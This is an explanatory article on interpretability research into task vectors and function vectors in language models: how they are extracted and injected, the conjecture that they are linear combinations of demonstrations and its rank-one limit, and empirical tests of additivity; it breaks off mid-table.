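# Task Vectors as Linear Combinations of Demonstrations, and the Rank Limit on Injecting a Single Vector

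## What is a task vector, and what does it mean to inject one?

A task vector is a list of numbers that a researcher reads out of the middle of a language model while the model processes a few examples of a task. Injecting the vector means copying it into the same model at the same depth while the model processes a prompt with no examples. The model will often do the task anyway. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced the procedure and borrowed the name from earlier work, where it meant something different, a direction in a model's weights.

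The procedure came from a question about in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will probably continue with "Yellow". Each example, an input with its output, is called a demonstration. "Corn" is the query, the new input that needs an output. The arrow is only a separator, but it turns out to be important. Since the weights don't change, whatever the model has picked up about colours must be somewhere in the numbers it computes during this one pass, and Hendel and colleagues tried to find where.

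### Hidden states and attention

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols such as the arrow) and turns each token into a vector. It then sends these vectors up through a stack of layers. At every layer each token position holds one vector, its hidden state, and the layer changes that vector by adding things to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state after layer l as

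h(l) = h(l−1) + m(l) + a(l,1) + a(l,2) + … + a(l,J)

Here m(l) comes from a small feed-forward network that works on this position alone, and each a(l,j) comes from one of the layer's J attention heads. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its hidden states are 4,096 numbers long, so a task vector from that model is too. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

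Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a head's work at a given position as a weighted sum:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

The head scores each position up to and including the current one, t, by how well it matches position t. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights w that add up to one. Each v is the hidden state at that position after the head's own matrix has transformed it. Positions after t get no weight because the model predicts text from left to right. Heads at the last arrow in a prompt can therefore draw on every demonstration and the query.

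### Extraction and injection

Suppose the task is antonyms. The procedure of Hendel and colleagues then goes like this.

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, dark →". The word "dark" is a dummy query. Nobody wants its antonym, but the prompt needs something in that slot.
2. At some layer l, store the hidden state of the last arrow. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a fresh prompt, "big →", with no demonstrations. When the computation reaches layer l, overwrite the hidden state of the arrow with the stored vector. This is the injection.
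4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and look at the next token. If it is "small", the injection worked.

Each restriction closes a loophole. With the real query in the first prompt, the stored vector might simply contain the answer. With the demonstrations still present in the second prompt, the upper layers could go back and read them. The dummy query and the bare prompt rule out both, so the vector is the only route by which information about antonyms can get from the first run to the second. (Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, and it performed poorly.)

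After the injection, the model can still use "big" in its answer because the position of "big" keeps its own hidden states, and attention heads above layer l can read them. The injection erases whatever the arrow had gathered about "big", and the vector comes from a prompt in which "big" never appeared. So the vector, which is the same 4,096 numbers whether the query is "big" or "wet", has to supply the rule, and the upper layers have to find the input and apply the rule to it.

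The procedure works only if l is an intermediate layer. If the arrow's vector is overwritten at the very top, the model answers "light" to every query, because the final hidden state alone determines the next token and this one came from "dark →". Overwriting it at the very bottom, before any attention has run, changes nothing, because there the arrow's vector is the same in every prompt (leaving aside how the model marks positions). The layer has to be late enough that the arrow's vector carries information from the demonstrations, and early enough that the model can still attend to the new query. Hendel and colleagues ran the procedure at different layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, large and small.

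They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Injection kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models with neither demonstrations nor vector reached only 10–20%. That is a striking result for a single vector. The average does hide a wide spread, as a few of their figures show:

| Model and task | Query alone | Injected vector | Demonstrations |
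|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, lower to upper case | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B, previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-J 6B, upper to lower case | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Two further checks suggest that the vector represents the task. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query each time, and vectors for one task lay closer to each other than to those for other tasks. They also left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. The model followed the vector 78% of the time when the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, and 95% of the time when the demonstrations turned verbs into the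 past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form.

Todd and colleagues developed function vectors at the same time as task vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, rather than a whole hidden state. These heads are the ones that do most to restore the right answer in prompts with scrambled demonstrations. A function vector is added to the hidden state at the last token instead of replacing it, as a task vector does.

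In GPT-J, adding a vector built from ten selected heads raised accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Adding the average of the whole hidden state raised it to only 9.5%. Addition may have a drawback, though. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that task vectors did better than function vectors on their harder tasks and at later layers. They suggest that replacement can erase what earlier layers computed, while addition leaves it in place.

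### What later tests found

The two founding papers used older models and mostly easy tasks with one-word answers, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works on newer models or harder tasks. Hendel and colleagues warned that harder tasks might need more than one vector.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the procedure on newer models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, more demonstrations gave a better vector. The exceptions were two tasks that ask for the number of colours or of fruits in a list of three. The Gemma models learned to count reasonably well from the demonstrations, but a vector made from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy.

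The same experiments showed that the effect depends on which token the hidden state comes from. Li and colleagues took hidden states from other formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the line break before the answer, and injected them at the matching positions. Accuracy stayed near zero for most tasks, even though a simple linear classifier could identify the prompt's task almost perfectly from the same hidden states. Evidently, a classifier's success in identifying a task from a hidden state doesn't mean that injecting that state will make the model do the task.

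Yanaka and Yamamoto saw a similar split within a single subject, negation. Vectors for picking out the negating word in a sentence ("not", "no") reached about 90% accuracy on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3-4B. Vectors for marking which part of the sentence the negation covers scored between 0 and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format. Again, they tested only sentences that the models handle correctly with ten demonstrations, so the low scores can't be explained by the models being unable to do the task.

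Some fairly elaborate operations transfer well. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) summed the outputs of 122 heads in a 32-billion-parameter coding model just before it wrote the next step of a Python program. Injecting this sum while the model wrote a C++ program produced the same operation in up to 96% of cases, according to a language-model judge that gave credit for partial matches. The models and method differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the comparison is loose. Still, a task's difficulty for people is clearly a poor guide to whether it will transfer, since a vector can carry a programming step from one language to another yet fail at counting three fruits.

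### Outer products and rank

A better yardstick might come from linear algebra, which has a standard way to measure how varied the outputs of a mapping are. A matrix W is a mapping: it takes a vector x and returns another vector, Wx. The simplest non-zero matrices are outer products. The outer product of two vectors u and v, written uvᵀ, has the number uᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. Applied to an input x it gives

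(uvᵀ)x = u(v·x)

where v·x is the dot product, a single number that measures how far x points along v. So the output is always u times some number. The input can stretch u, shrink it or flip its sign, and that is all it can do.

The outer product of u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). It sends (1, 0) to (3, 6) and (0, 1) to (1, 2), both multiples of u, and it sends (1, −3) to zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so this matrix has rank one.

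By contrast, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two coordinates, sending (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). Neither output is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank two and can't be written as a single outer product. It equals the sum of two outer products, (0, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 0)(0, 1)ᵀ. In general, a matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r outer products, but no fewer.

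Linear attention connects this idea to language models. It is attention without the softmax, so the weight on a position is just the raw matching score. Suppose each demonstration sits at one position that holds both its input xᵢ and its output yᵢ, and a head scores that position by the dot product of xᵢ with the query x and returns yᵢ. The head's output is then the sum of the terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which equals (y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)x. The head therefore multiplies the query by a matrix to which each demonstration contributes one outer product. With the demonstrations (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0), the matrix is the swap from the last paragraph, and it maps the query (2, 5) to (5, 2). This algebra doesn't hold with the softmax, which is why *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves its results for transformers with linear attention. Actual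 language models keep the softmax and put feed-forward networks between the attention layers, so we can use a proof about linear attention to predict their behavior, but not to guarantee it.

Dong and colleagues predict that a task vector is roughly a weighted sum of the demonstrations, that it works like a single demonstration once injected, and that it can therefore convey only a rank-one mapping. If they are right, there should be tasks that a model does well when given demonstrations but can't do with a single injected task vector, however many demonstrations went into the vector.

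## Why would a transformer form a task vector by summing its demonstrations?

The idea that a task vector is a weighted sum of demonstrations comes from a theory of very simple transformers that do linear regression. In that setting, a weighted sum of demonstrations is itself a valid demonstration of the same task, so a model could sensibly store it. The theory is less convincing on whether training would lead a model to do so.

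### Two wordings of the conjecture

Dong and colleagues have stated their central claim in two ways. In June 2025 they called it the Linear Combination Conjecture and described task vectors as "single in-context demonstrations formed through linear combinations of the original ones". The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is called Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations. In it, they write that task vectors encode "single in-context demonstrations distilled from the original ones".

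Both wordings describe a task vector as a single demonstration, but the 2026 wording leaves the linear combination out of the claim itself. "Distilled" could mean a weighted sum, a nonlinear blend of the demonstrations, or a copy of one typical example. The 2026 wording is therefore harder to refute. It could still be true if someone showed that a language model's task vectors aren't weighted sums at all, which would make the 2025 wording false. The rank limit still applies under the 2026 wording, because it depends only on the vector working as one demonstration, however the model made it.

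The theorems and propositions below are those of the June 2025 version.

### Linear regression as a prompt

In the theory, a task is a matrix W, and each demonstration is an input vector xᵢ with its output yᵢ = Wxᵢ. The model receives n demonstrations and a query x, and has to produce Wx without being given W. Every prompt uses a new random W, so the model can do well only by estimating W from the demonstrations. Training reduces the average squared distance between the model's output and Wx.

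Each token is a vector with two halves, one for an input and one for an output. If (a | b) stands for a token with a in the input half and b in the output half, the three prompt formats look like this:

- One token per demonstration: (x₁ | y₁), (x₂ | y₂), …, (x | 0)
- Two tokens per demonstration: (x₁ | 0), (0 | y₁), …, (x | 0), (0 | 0)
- Three tokens per demonstration: (x₁ | 0), (0 | 0), (0 | y₁), …, (x | 0), (0 | 0), (0 | 0)

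The one-token format simplifies the algebra but doesn't resemble a real prompt. The three-token format follows the pattern of "hot → cold". Its middle token represents the arrow and starts out empty because an arrow contains no information about the task. In every format, the model writes its answer into the output half of the last token.

### Attention as gradient descent

Gradient descent is a standard way to estimate W from examples. Start with the guess Ŵ = 0, measure the squared error on the demonstrations, and move Ŵ a little in the direction that reduces this error fastest. One step is

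Ŵ ← Ŵ + η(r₁x₁ᵀ + … + rₙxₙᵀ)

where η is the step size and rᵢ = yᵢ − Ŵxᵢ is the residual, the part of yᵢ that the current guess fails to predict. On the first step Ŵ is zero, so the residuals are just the outputs, and the new estimate is η(y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ). For the query x, this estimate predicts η times the sum of the terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x). A linear-attention head computes the same sum when each token holds a whole demonstration, so one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent.

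Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate and the task is multiplication by 3. With the demonstrations 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and η = 0.1, the first estimate is 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5. That leaves residuals of 1.5 and 3, so the second estimate is 1.5 + 0.1 × (1.5×1 + 3×2) = 2.25. The third is 2.625, and each step halves the distance to the correct answer, 3.

A transformer with more layers can take more gradient descent steps, because each layer updates every token, not just the last. A layer computes a prediction for each xᵢ as well as for the query. If its weights have the right sign, it subtracts each xᵢ's prediction from the stored yᵢ, so the next layer receives the residuals in place of the outputs. A layer can also shrink the stored inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which makes later steps progress more evenly in all directions. This variant of gradient descent is known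 as GD++.

### Joining each input to its output

This recipe needs xᵢ and yᵢ in the same token, since the head scores a token by its input half and returns its output half. The two-token format puts them in separate tokens, so no token has both an input to match and an output to return. In Theorem 1, the first layer solves this problem by joining each input to its output, and the remaining layers do gradient descent.

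To follow the joining, it helps to write out what a layer does. Apart from a constant factor, a layer in this theory changes token t as follows:

new input half of t = old input half + A × sum over s of w(s,t) × (input half of s)

new output half of t = old output half + B × sum over s of w(s,t) × (output half of s)

w(s,t) = (input half of s)ᵀ C (input half of t) + D(s,t)

The sums run over every token s except the last. The layer learns A, B, C and D. The weight w(s,t) has one part that depends on content, through C, and another that depends only on the two tokens' positions, through D.

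The first layer can use D to connect the two tokens of each demonstration. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate of a vector and triples the second, so that (1, 0) goes to (2, 0). The prompt contains this demonstration as two tokens, (1, 0 | 0, 0) and (0, 0 | 2, 0). If the layer adds each token to the other, both become (1, 0 | 2, 0), and the next layer can process them as one-token demonstrations.

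Joining each input to its output should use up one of the model's layers, and in practice it uses up nearly that much. Dong and colleagues trained small models with two and three layers on vectors of four numbers. In the two-token format, the lowest error of an L-layer model fell between the errors of one-token models with L and L − 1 layers. The joining doesn't take up the whole first layer because that layer can also match the inputs with one another before their outputs are attached. It can therefore carry out the half of a GD++ step that changes only the inputs.

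A language model doesn't reserve half of each word's vector for inputs and the other half for outputs. Theorem 5 relaxes this assumption by placing xᵢ and yᵢ in the same half of their respective tokens and leaving the other half empty. The first layer copies xᵢ into the empty half of the token that holds yᵢ, and the later layers proceed as before. This requires hidden states with twice as many numbers as an input, which a real model can easily accommodate. However, Theorem 5 covers only the two-token format, which has no arrows, so it doesn't extend the result about task vectors.

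### What the arrow token can collect

An arrow token has an empty input half, so the content part of its weights is always zero in the first layer. The token can therefore take in information there only by position, through D.

Theorem 2 deals with the three-token format. The form of D in this theorem includes a term through which each arrow can collect a weighted sum of all the demonstrations. The arrow's hidden state then becomes, apart from a scale factor on each half,

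(Xβ | Yβ), where Xβ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and Yβ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

The weights β₁ to βₙ are fixed once training ends and depend only on a demonstration's position, so the third demonstration gets the same weight whatever it contains.

The useful property of this vector follows in one line. Since every yᵢ is Wxᵢ,

Yβ = β₁Wx₁ + … + βₙWxₙ = W(Xβ)

So the output half is exactly what the task would give for the input half. For example, if W doubles the first coordinate and triples the second, then weighting the demonstrations (1, 0) → (2, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 3) by one half each leaves the arrow holding the input (0.5, 0.5) and the output (1, 1.5). This task vector is itself a correct demonstration of W, even though the pair did not appear in the prompt, and later layers can use it like any other demonstration.

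The argument requires the task to be linear and the input and output halves of each arrow to use the same weights. Nothing guarantees that a blend of "hot" and "up" has the blend of "cold" and "down" as its opposite, unless the model represents words so that antonymy is close to a linear mapping. If an arrow collected the average of x₁ and x₂ but only y₁, its output half would not match its input half. The form of D in Theorem 2 guarantees that the weights match.

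### What a critical point establishes

Theorems 1, 2 and 5 concern critical points of the training error, where the gradient is zero and so gradient-based training stops. Minima are critical points, and so are saddles, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

Strictly speaking, the theorems prove that some weights of a certain form make the gradient arbitrarily close to zero. In Theorem 1, for instance, A and B are multiples of the identity matrix, C is a multiple of the inverse covariance of the inputs, and D treats all the demonstrations alike. The proof adapts a technique from *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) and runs roughly as follows.

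1. Start from weights of the chosen form and consider any small change to them, whether or not it keeps the form.
2. Average this change over the symmetries of the problem. Rotating random inputs, shuffling the demonstrations or flipping the sign of a whole demonstration leaves the distribution of prompts the same.
3. The averaged change keeps the form, and it reduces the error at least as fast as the original change.
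4. So one can keep following the gradient without leaving the form. If the gradient always stayed above some positive size, the error would fall forever. A squared error can't go below zero, so the gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero.

The structure arises because the demonstrations are interchangeable, so there are solutions that treat them alike. But the argument doesn't show that training reaches these weights from a random start or that they give the lowest possible error, and it doesn't rule out critical points with a quite different structure. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't prove that trained transformers do gradient descent.

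The analysis also assumes a restricted model, in which input halves and output halves never mix within a layer, output halves play no part in matching, and content and position contribute separately to the weights. Each layer has a single attention head, with no softmax and no feed-forward network. Much of the result follows from these restrictions. Because the arrow is empty and can attend only by position, anything it collects in the first layer has to be a weighted sum, regardless of the training error.

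Theorem 2 has a further difficulty, which I think is the most serious in the theory. All the arrow tokens start out empty, so shuffling them or flipping their signs, independently of the inputs and outputs, leaves the prompt unchanged. Averaging over these extra symmetries zeroes every entry of D that connects an arrow to a demonstration. The proof therefore uses a smaller set of weights that lacks the term that fills the arrows, and then uses the fact that this set lies inside the larger one.

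That logic is valid, but at the near-critical points in the proof, the arrows stay empty. The theorem is therefore compatible with task vectors but doesn't require them, so explaining why they emerge takes a separate argument.

### Why arrows alone don't lower the error

Suppose that the arrows do collect weighted sums. Each arrow then acts as one more demonstration in the second layer, and in a two-layer model the estimate of W becomes

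Ŵ = a(y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ) + b × sum over arrows of (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

where a and b are numbers that depend on the model's weights, and each arrow has its own β.

The second term can do harm. With two demonstrations and an arrow that averages them, β = (½, ½), the arrow contributes

¼(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + y₁x₂ᵀ + y₂x₁ᵀ)

The last two products pair an output with the wrong input. Since the inputs are random and independent of each other, these products average to zero over many prompts, but in any single prompt they are noise. A second arrow with β = (½, −½) contributes the same four products, with a minus sign on the two mismatched ones. Adding the two arrows cancels the noise and leaves ½(y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ).

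Proposition 3 generalizes this to two-layer models whose weights have the form in Theorem 2. At the lowest error, the arrows' weights cancel all the mismatched products and give every demonstration the same total, while the query gets no weight in any arrow. If Λ has one row per demonstration and one column per arrow, ΛΛᵀ must be a multiple of the identity. So the arrows can't all store the same average. Their weight vectors must point in different directions and cover all n dimensions evenly.

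But once the wrong products cancel, only a multiple of y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ remains, which the demonstrations already supply. A model with empty arrows and a larger value of a would reach the same estimate, so the arrows don't improve it. This matches the training runs, where the lowest errors for two- and three-layer models were almost the same in the three-token format as in the two-token format, which has no arrows.

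Proposition 3 also doesn't single out the last arrow, where researchers usually read the task vector. With two demonstrations there are three arrows, counting the one after the query. The weights (½, ½), (½, −½) and (0, 0) satisfy the proposition, but a task vector extracted from the last arrow would then be all zeros.

### Dropout as a reason to keep copies

Proposition 6 explains why training would favor these sums. It adds token-wise dropout, which keeps each token from one layer to the next only with some probability p during training. If dropout removes a demonstration's tokens, its content can survive in an arrow that stored it as part of a sum. With dropout, storing these sums in the arrows therefore lowers the training error.

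Dropout also affects how the weights are shared out. For a given total of squared weights, the best arrangement minimises a combination of four quantities:

- the sum of the fourth powers of all the weights
- the same kind of sum for each demonstration's total across arrows
- the same again for each arrow's total across demonstrations
- a measure of how far the weight vectors are from the even spread of Proposition 3

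For weights whose squares have a fixed sum, the sum of fourth powers is larger when the weight is concentrated. If the squares of two weights add up to 1, their fourth powers add up to 1 when one weight is zero, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. The first two quantities are therefore smaller when the weight is spread over many entries and over all the demonstrations. The third is the one that matters for the last arrow, because it penalizes an arrangement that leaves an arrow empty.

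Real language models have causal attention, in which a token can draw only on what came before it. Under this restriction, Proposition 6 leads to larger weights for later demonstrations. This is roughly because the first demonstration can contribute to nearly every arrow in the prompt, while the last can contribute only to the arrows at the end. Those final arrows must give more weight to the late demonstrations to even out the total contributions. Dong and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models.

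Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always use dropout when they train language models, so this explanation may not apply to all task vectors in practice. They suggest that position encodings and normalization disturb the hidden states enough to have the same effect. That may be right, but Proposition 6 covers only the random deletion of tokens, and they offer no corresponding proof for other disturbances.

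The paper's own toy models complicate this explanation. Injecting the last arrow's hidden state from a trained linear transformer into a prompt without demonstrations worked about as well as giving one demonstration, so that arrow can't have been empty. Yet the description of the training doesn't mention dropout. It does mention that A, B and C could only be multiples of the identity, that D began with random values, and that a penalty on large weights helped simplify the solutions. A two-layer model's error is the same whether the arrows are full or empty, so their final contents might depend on the starting values or on the penalty.

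Some independent evidence suggests that ordinary training only weakly encourages task vectors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks to watch task vectors form. Task vectors emerged under certain conditions, but the models could encode a task weakly or without storing it in any one place. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term to the training error to encourage strong task vectors. This is what we would expect if forming a task vector is compatible with low training error but does little to reduce it.

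### From the toy model to a real prompt

Unlike a normal prompt, each prompt in the toy model ends with an empty token. The task vector forms at the last arrow, and the answer forms in the empty token after it. A normal prompt ends at the arrow, so one hidden state has to hold both. Proposition 7 shows that this is possible. For any linear-attention model with one head and the extra token, there is a model without the token that gives the same output, using two heads and hidden states twice as wide. One head builds the task vector and the other builds the answer, in separate halves of the last token's hidden state. Since language models have many heads and very wide hidden states, the extra token is probably a harmless convenience. However, the proposition shows only that such a model exists, not that training would produce it.

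Most of the paper's stated limitations concern this gap between the toy model and real ones. The analysis uses linear attention and synthetic tasks, which may miss much of what happens in a large language model. The theory concentrates on middle-layer representations and doesn't fully account for interactions across deeper layers, for layer normalization or for multi-head attention. The paper presents the conjecture as a plausible explanation that may not fully characterize in-context learning.

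Dong and colleagues also point out that the linear model wrongly predicts that every arrow token counts equally toward the answer, as one demonstration among many. In language models, the last arrow dominates. When Hendel and colleagues injected a vector that conflicted with the demonstrations in the prompt, the language model mostly performed the vector's task. In the linear model, one arrow should not so easily outweigh all the other arrows and the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to causal attention, because only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt.

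## Are task vectors in language models really sums of demonstration representations?

Task vectors are roughly sums of demonstration representations, at least in the part that comes from attention heads. When a language model reads five demonstrations, the output of those heads at the last arrow token is close to a weighted sum of five parts, one for each demonstration. But the parts aren't independent, because the model's representations of later demonstrations depend on the earlier ones.

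The linear-combination account makes three claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another:

- Additivity: the vector is approximately a weighted sum of parts, one per demonstration.
- Independence: each part depends only on its own demonstration.
- Equivalence: once injected, the sum works as a single demonstration.

All three hold in the linear transformers of the previous section, but in a language model some could hold without the others. The contributions could add up without being independent, just as a football team's score is the sum of its players' goals even though the players pass to each other. A vector could also be an exact sum and still not work like a demonstration, if the model uses it in some other way.

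### Rebuilding a function vector from its parts

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested additivity on six open models: Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They used ten tasks with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Five tasks were ordinary, such as naming a country's capital or an athlete's sport, and the other five included deliberately ambiguous demonstrations.

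They worked with function vectors, but computed a separate one for every prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. This let them ask how a prompt's own demonstrations combine:

1. Select the heads by the method of Todd and colleagues. For Gemma-2 2B, they used 20 heads.
2. Run a prompt with n demonstrations and add up these heads' outputs at the last arrow token (in their prompts, a tab). This is the full vector v.
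3. Run the prompt again with the attention masked, so that the last arrow token can draw only on the first demonstration and the query. The same heads now give the part v₁. Repeat this for each of the other demonstrations.
4. Find the weights w₁ to wₙ that bring w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ as close as possible to v.

This test can fail even though an attention head's output is a weighted sum by definition. The head computes its weights from the prompt, through the softmax, so they can differ between prompts. Hiding some demonstrations can also change how the head divides its attention among the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts. With five demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, the same five weights had to reproduce a vector of 2,304 coordinates for every prompt in the batch.

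In Gemma-2 2B, the rebuilt vectors closely matched the real ones, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors. When injected into bare queries, they also recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy.

These figures are less impressive in light of a control in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt each vector from parts that belonged to other prompts for the same task. The mismatched parts still often reached a cosine of 0.80–0.85 and explained 70–80% of the variation. Function vectors for the same task point in similar directions, so almost any mixture of them approximates each one fairly well. Scrambling the coordinates of the parts reduced the cosine to nearly zero. The evidence for additivity is therefore that a prompt's own parts leave about half as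 much variation unexplained as the mismatched parts do.

Successful injection is even weaker evidence, because a vector from a different prompt for the same task would probably work too. In a preliminary check with 20 demonstrations, across two tasks and two Gemma models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 69% to 90% of the variation. The worst fit, for country capitals in Gemma-2 9B, was no better than mismatched parts often achieved in the main control. Yet injecting this rebuilt vector gave 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

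Function vectors also differ from task vectors. A task vector is a whole hidden state, which includes everything the nonlinear feed-forward networks have added at the last arrow token. So Wang and colleagues tested additivity where it was most likely to hold. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out nonlinear interactions elsewhere in the model.

### Signs of averaging in the whole hidden state

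The evidence on whole hidden states is less direct. Dong and colleagues used saliency maps, which score each connection between two token positions by multiplying its attention by how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in that attention. In layer 10 of their language model, each output token drew mainly on its own demonstration. In layer 12, the last arrow token drew on all the output tokens. Injection worked best at layer 13.

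This order of events is consistent with the theory, which requires each demonstration's input and output to get the same weight. If each output token already represents its whole demonstration when the last arrow token attends to it, one attention weight applies to both. But a saliency map only shows where information comes from, and it might look the same if the last arrow token combined that information nonlinearly.

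Dong and colleagues also changed one demonstration at a time and measured how far the task vector moved. Changes to later demonstrations moved it further, and the trend closely followed the weights that Proposition 6 predicts. I think this is a mild test of additivity. The proposition predicts a smooth decline from late demonstrations to early ones, which a general preference for recent text would also produce. Its four model-dependent constants also make a smooth trend easier to match.

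The statistical evidence comes from the same group at Ohio State University. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, mostly studied DeepSeek-Coder 7B on simple tasks with letters and lists, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. They collected 100 hidden states per task at the last arrow token and divided the spread within each task by the distance between tasks. This ratio fell through the early layers, reached its minimum at the middle layer where injection worked best, and then rose.

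They then varied the number of demonstrations, K, and split each task vector into three terms:

task vector = ideal vector + bias + individual deviation

The ideal vector is what the average task vector would approach as the number of demonstrations, K, grows without limit. The bias is the gap between the average vector for K demonstrations and this ideal, and the deviation is the gap between one prompt's vector and that average. The size of the bias and the variance of the deviations both shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K.

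Averages behave in just this way. The average of K dice rolls has a variance 1/K as large as that of one roll, because high and low rolls tend to cancel. For the bias, Jiang and colleagues analyzed a single layer of linear attention in which the query contributes one term and each of the K demonstrations contributes another. On average, its output is

1/(K+1) × (vector without demonstrations) + K/(K+1) × (ideal vector)

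So four demonstrations bring the vector four-fifths of the way to the ideal, and nine bring it nine-tenths of the way.

This also helps explain why an average over many prompts makes a better task vector than one prompt does, as Jiang and colleagues consistently found. A vector from a single prompt retains traces of its particular demonstrations and query that are irrelevant to the task, and averaging removes most of these traces. Averaging could also have lost useful information, because it mixes vectors from different queries.

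The analysis assumes that the demonstrations are independent random draws. Jiang and colleagues broke this assumption by lengthening prompts with repeats of the same demonstrations. Accuracy and the spread ratio hardly changed, whereas adding new demonstrations improved both. This is again how an average behaves, since repeating every number in a set leaves its average unchanged.

However, a smooth nonlinear function of an average would also show a 1/K decline, as would many other ways to estimate a task from independent examples. The fall and rise of the spread ratio across layers is even less specific to sums, since Jiang and colleagues also saw it in Mamba, a language model without attention heads. Their results are good evidence that the model pools its demonstrations, but only suggestive evidence that it does so by adding up their representations.

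### How demonstrations influence each other

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether Gemma-2 2B represents each demonstration independently by cutting connections between positions. They cut each connection by replacing the activations one position receives from another with activations from a prompt of random words. They chose five tasks on which the model scores 88–100%: copying, capitalizing words, forming past tenses, naming countries' capitals and naming athletes' sports.

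They first kept only the connections that independence would require. Each output could read its own input, and the last arrow token could read the outputs and the query. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and country capitals.

Bakalova and colleagues recovered most of the missing accuracy by restoring some connections between demonstrations. Most tasks needed only connections from each input to the next input, from each output to the next output, or both. Capitalization needed connections from each output to all later outputs. With ten demonstrations, models with these connections reached at least 90% of normal accuracy, and the same sets of connections also achieved this in the 9B and 27B models. The demonstrations influenced each other mainly in the lower half of the layers, before the last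 arrow token collected the results in the middle and upper layers.

So independence fails on at least some simple tasks. The experiments support the idea that the last arrow token gathers information from each demonstration, which additivity requires, but they didn't test whether it adds that information up. They are also evidence against one detail of the linear model, that every arrow token can collect a sum. Bakalova and colleagues cut all the connections involving separators other than the last one, and this did little harm to performance, especially with ten demonstrations.

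Wang and colleagues describe each demonstration as contributing "an independent task representation", but their results don't show that the normal model's task vector is a sum of parts computed in isolation. When they masked everything but the third demonstration and the query, the third demonstration's tokens had already attended to the first two, so its part could contain information from all three. They also ran a version of the model in which the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, and the parts again added up well, but in that version the parts are independent by construction.

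Comparing the two versions shows how much the demonstrations change each other's influence. These are the fitted weights of the five demonstrations, in order, for some of the tasks in Gemma-2 2B:

| Task | Demonstrations isolated | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Present to past | 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.25, 0.42 | 0.16, 0.32, 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 |
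| Present to past, ambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |
| Capitalization, ambiguous | 0.14, 0.30, 0.18, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.51, 0.00, 0.48, −0.09 |

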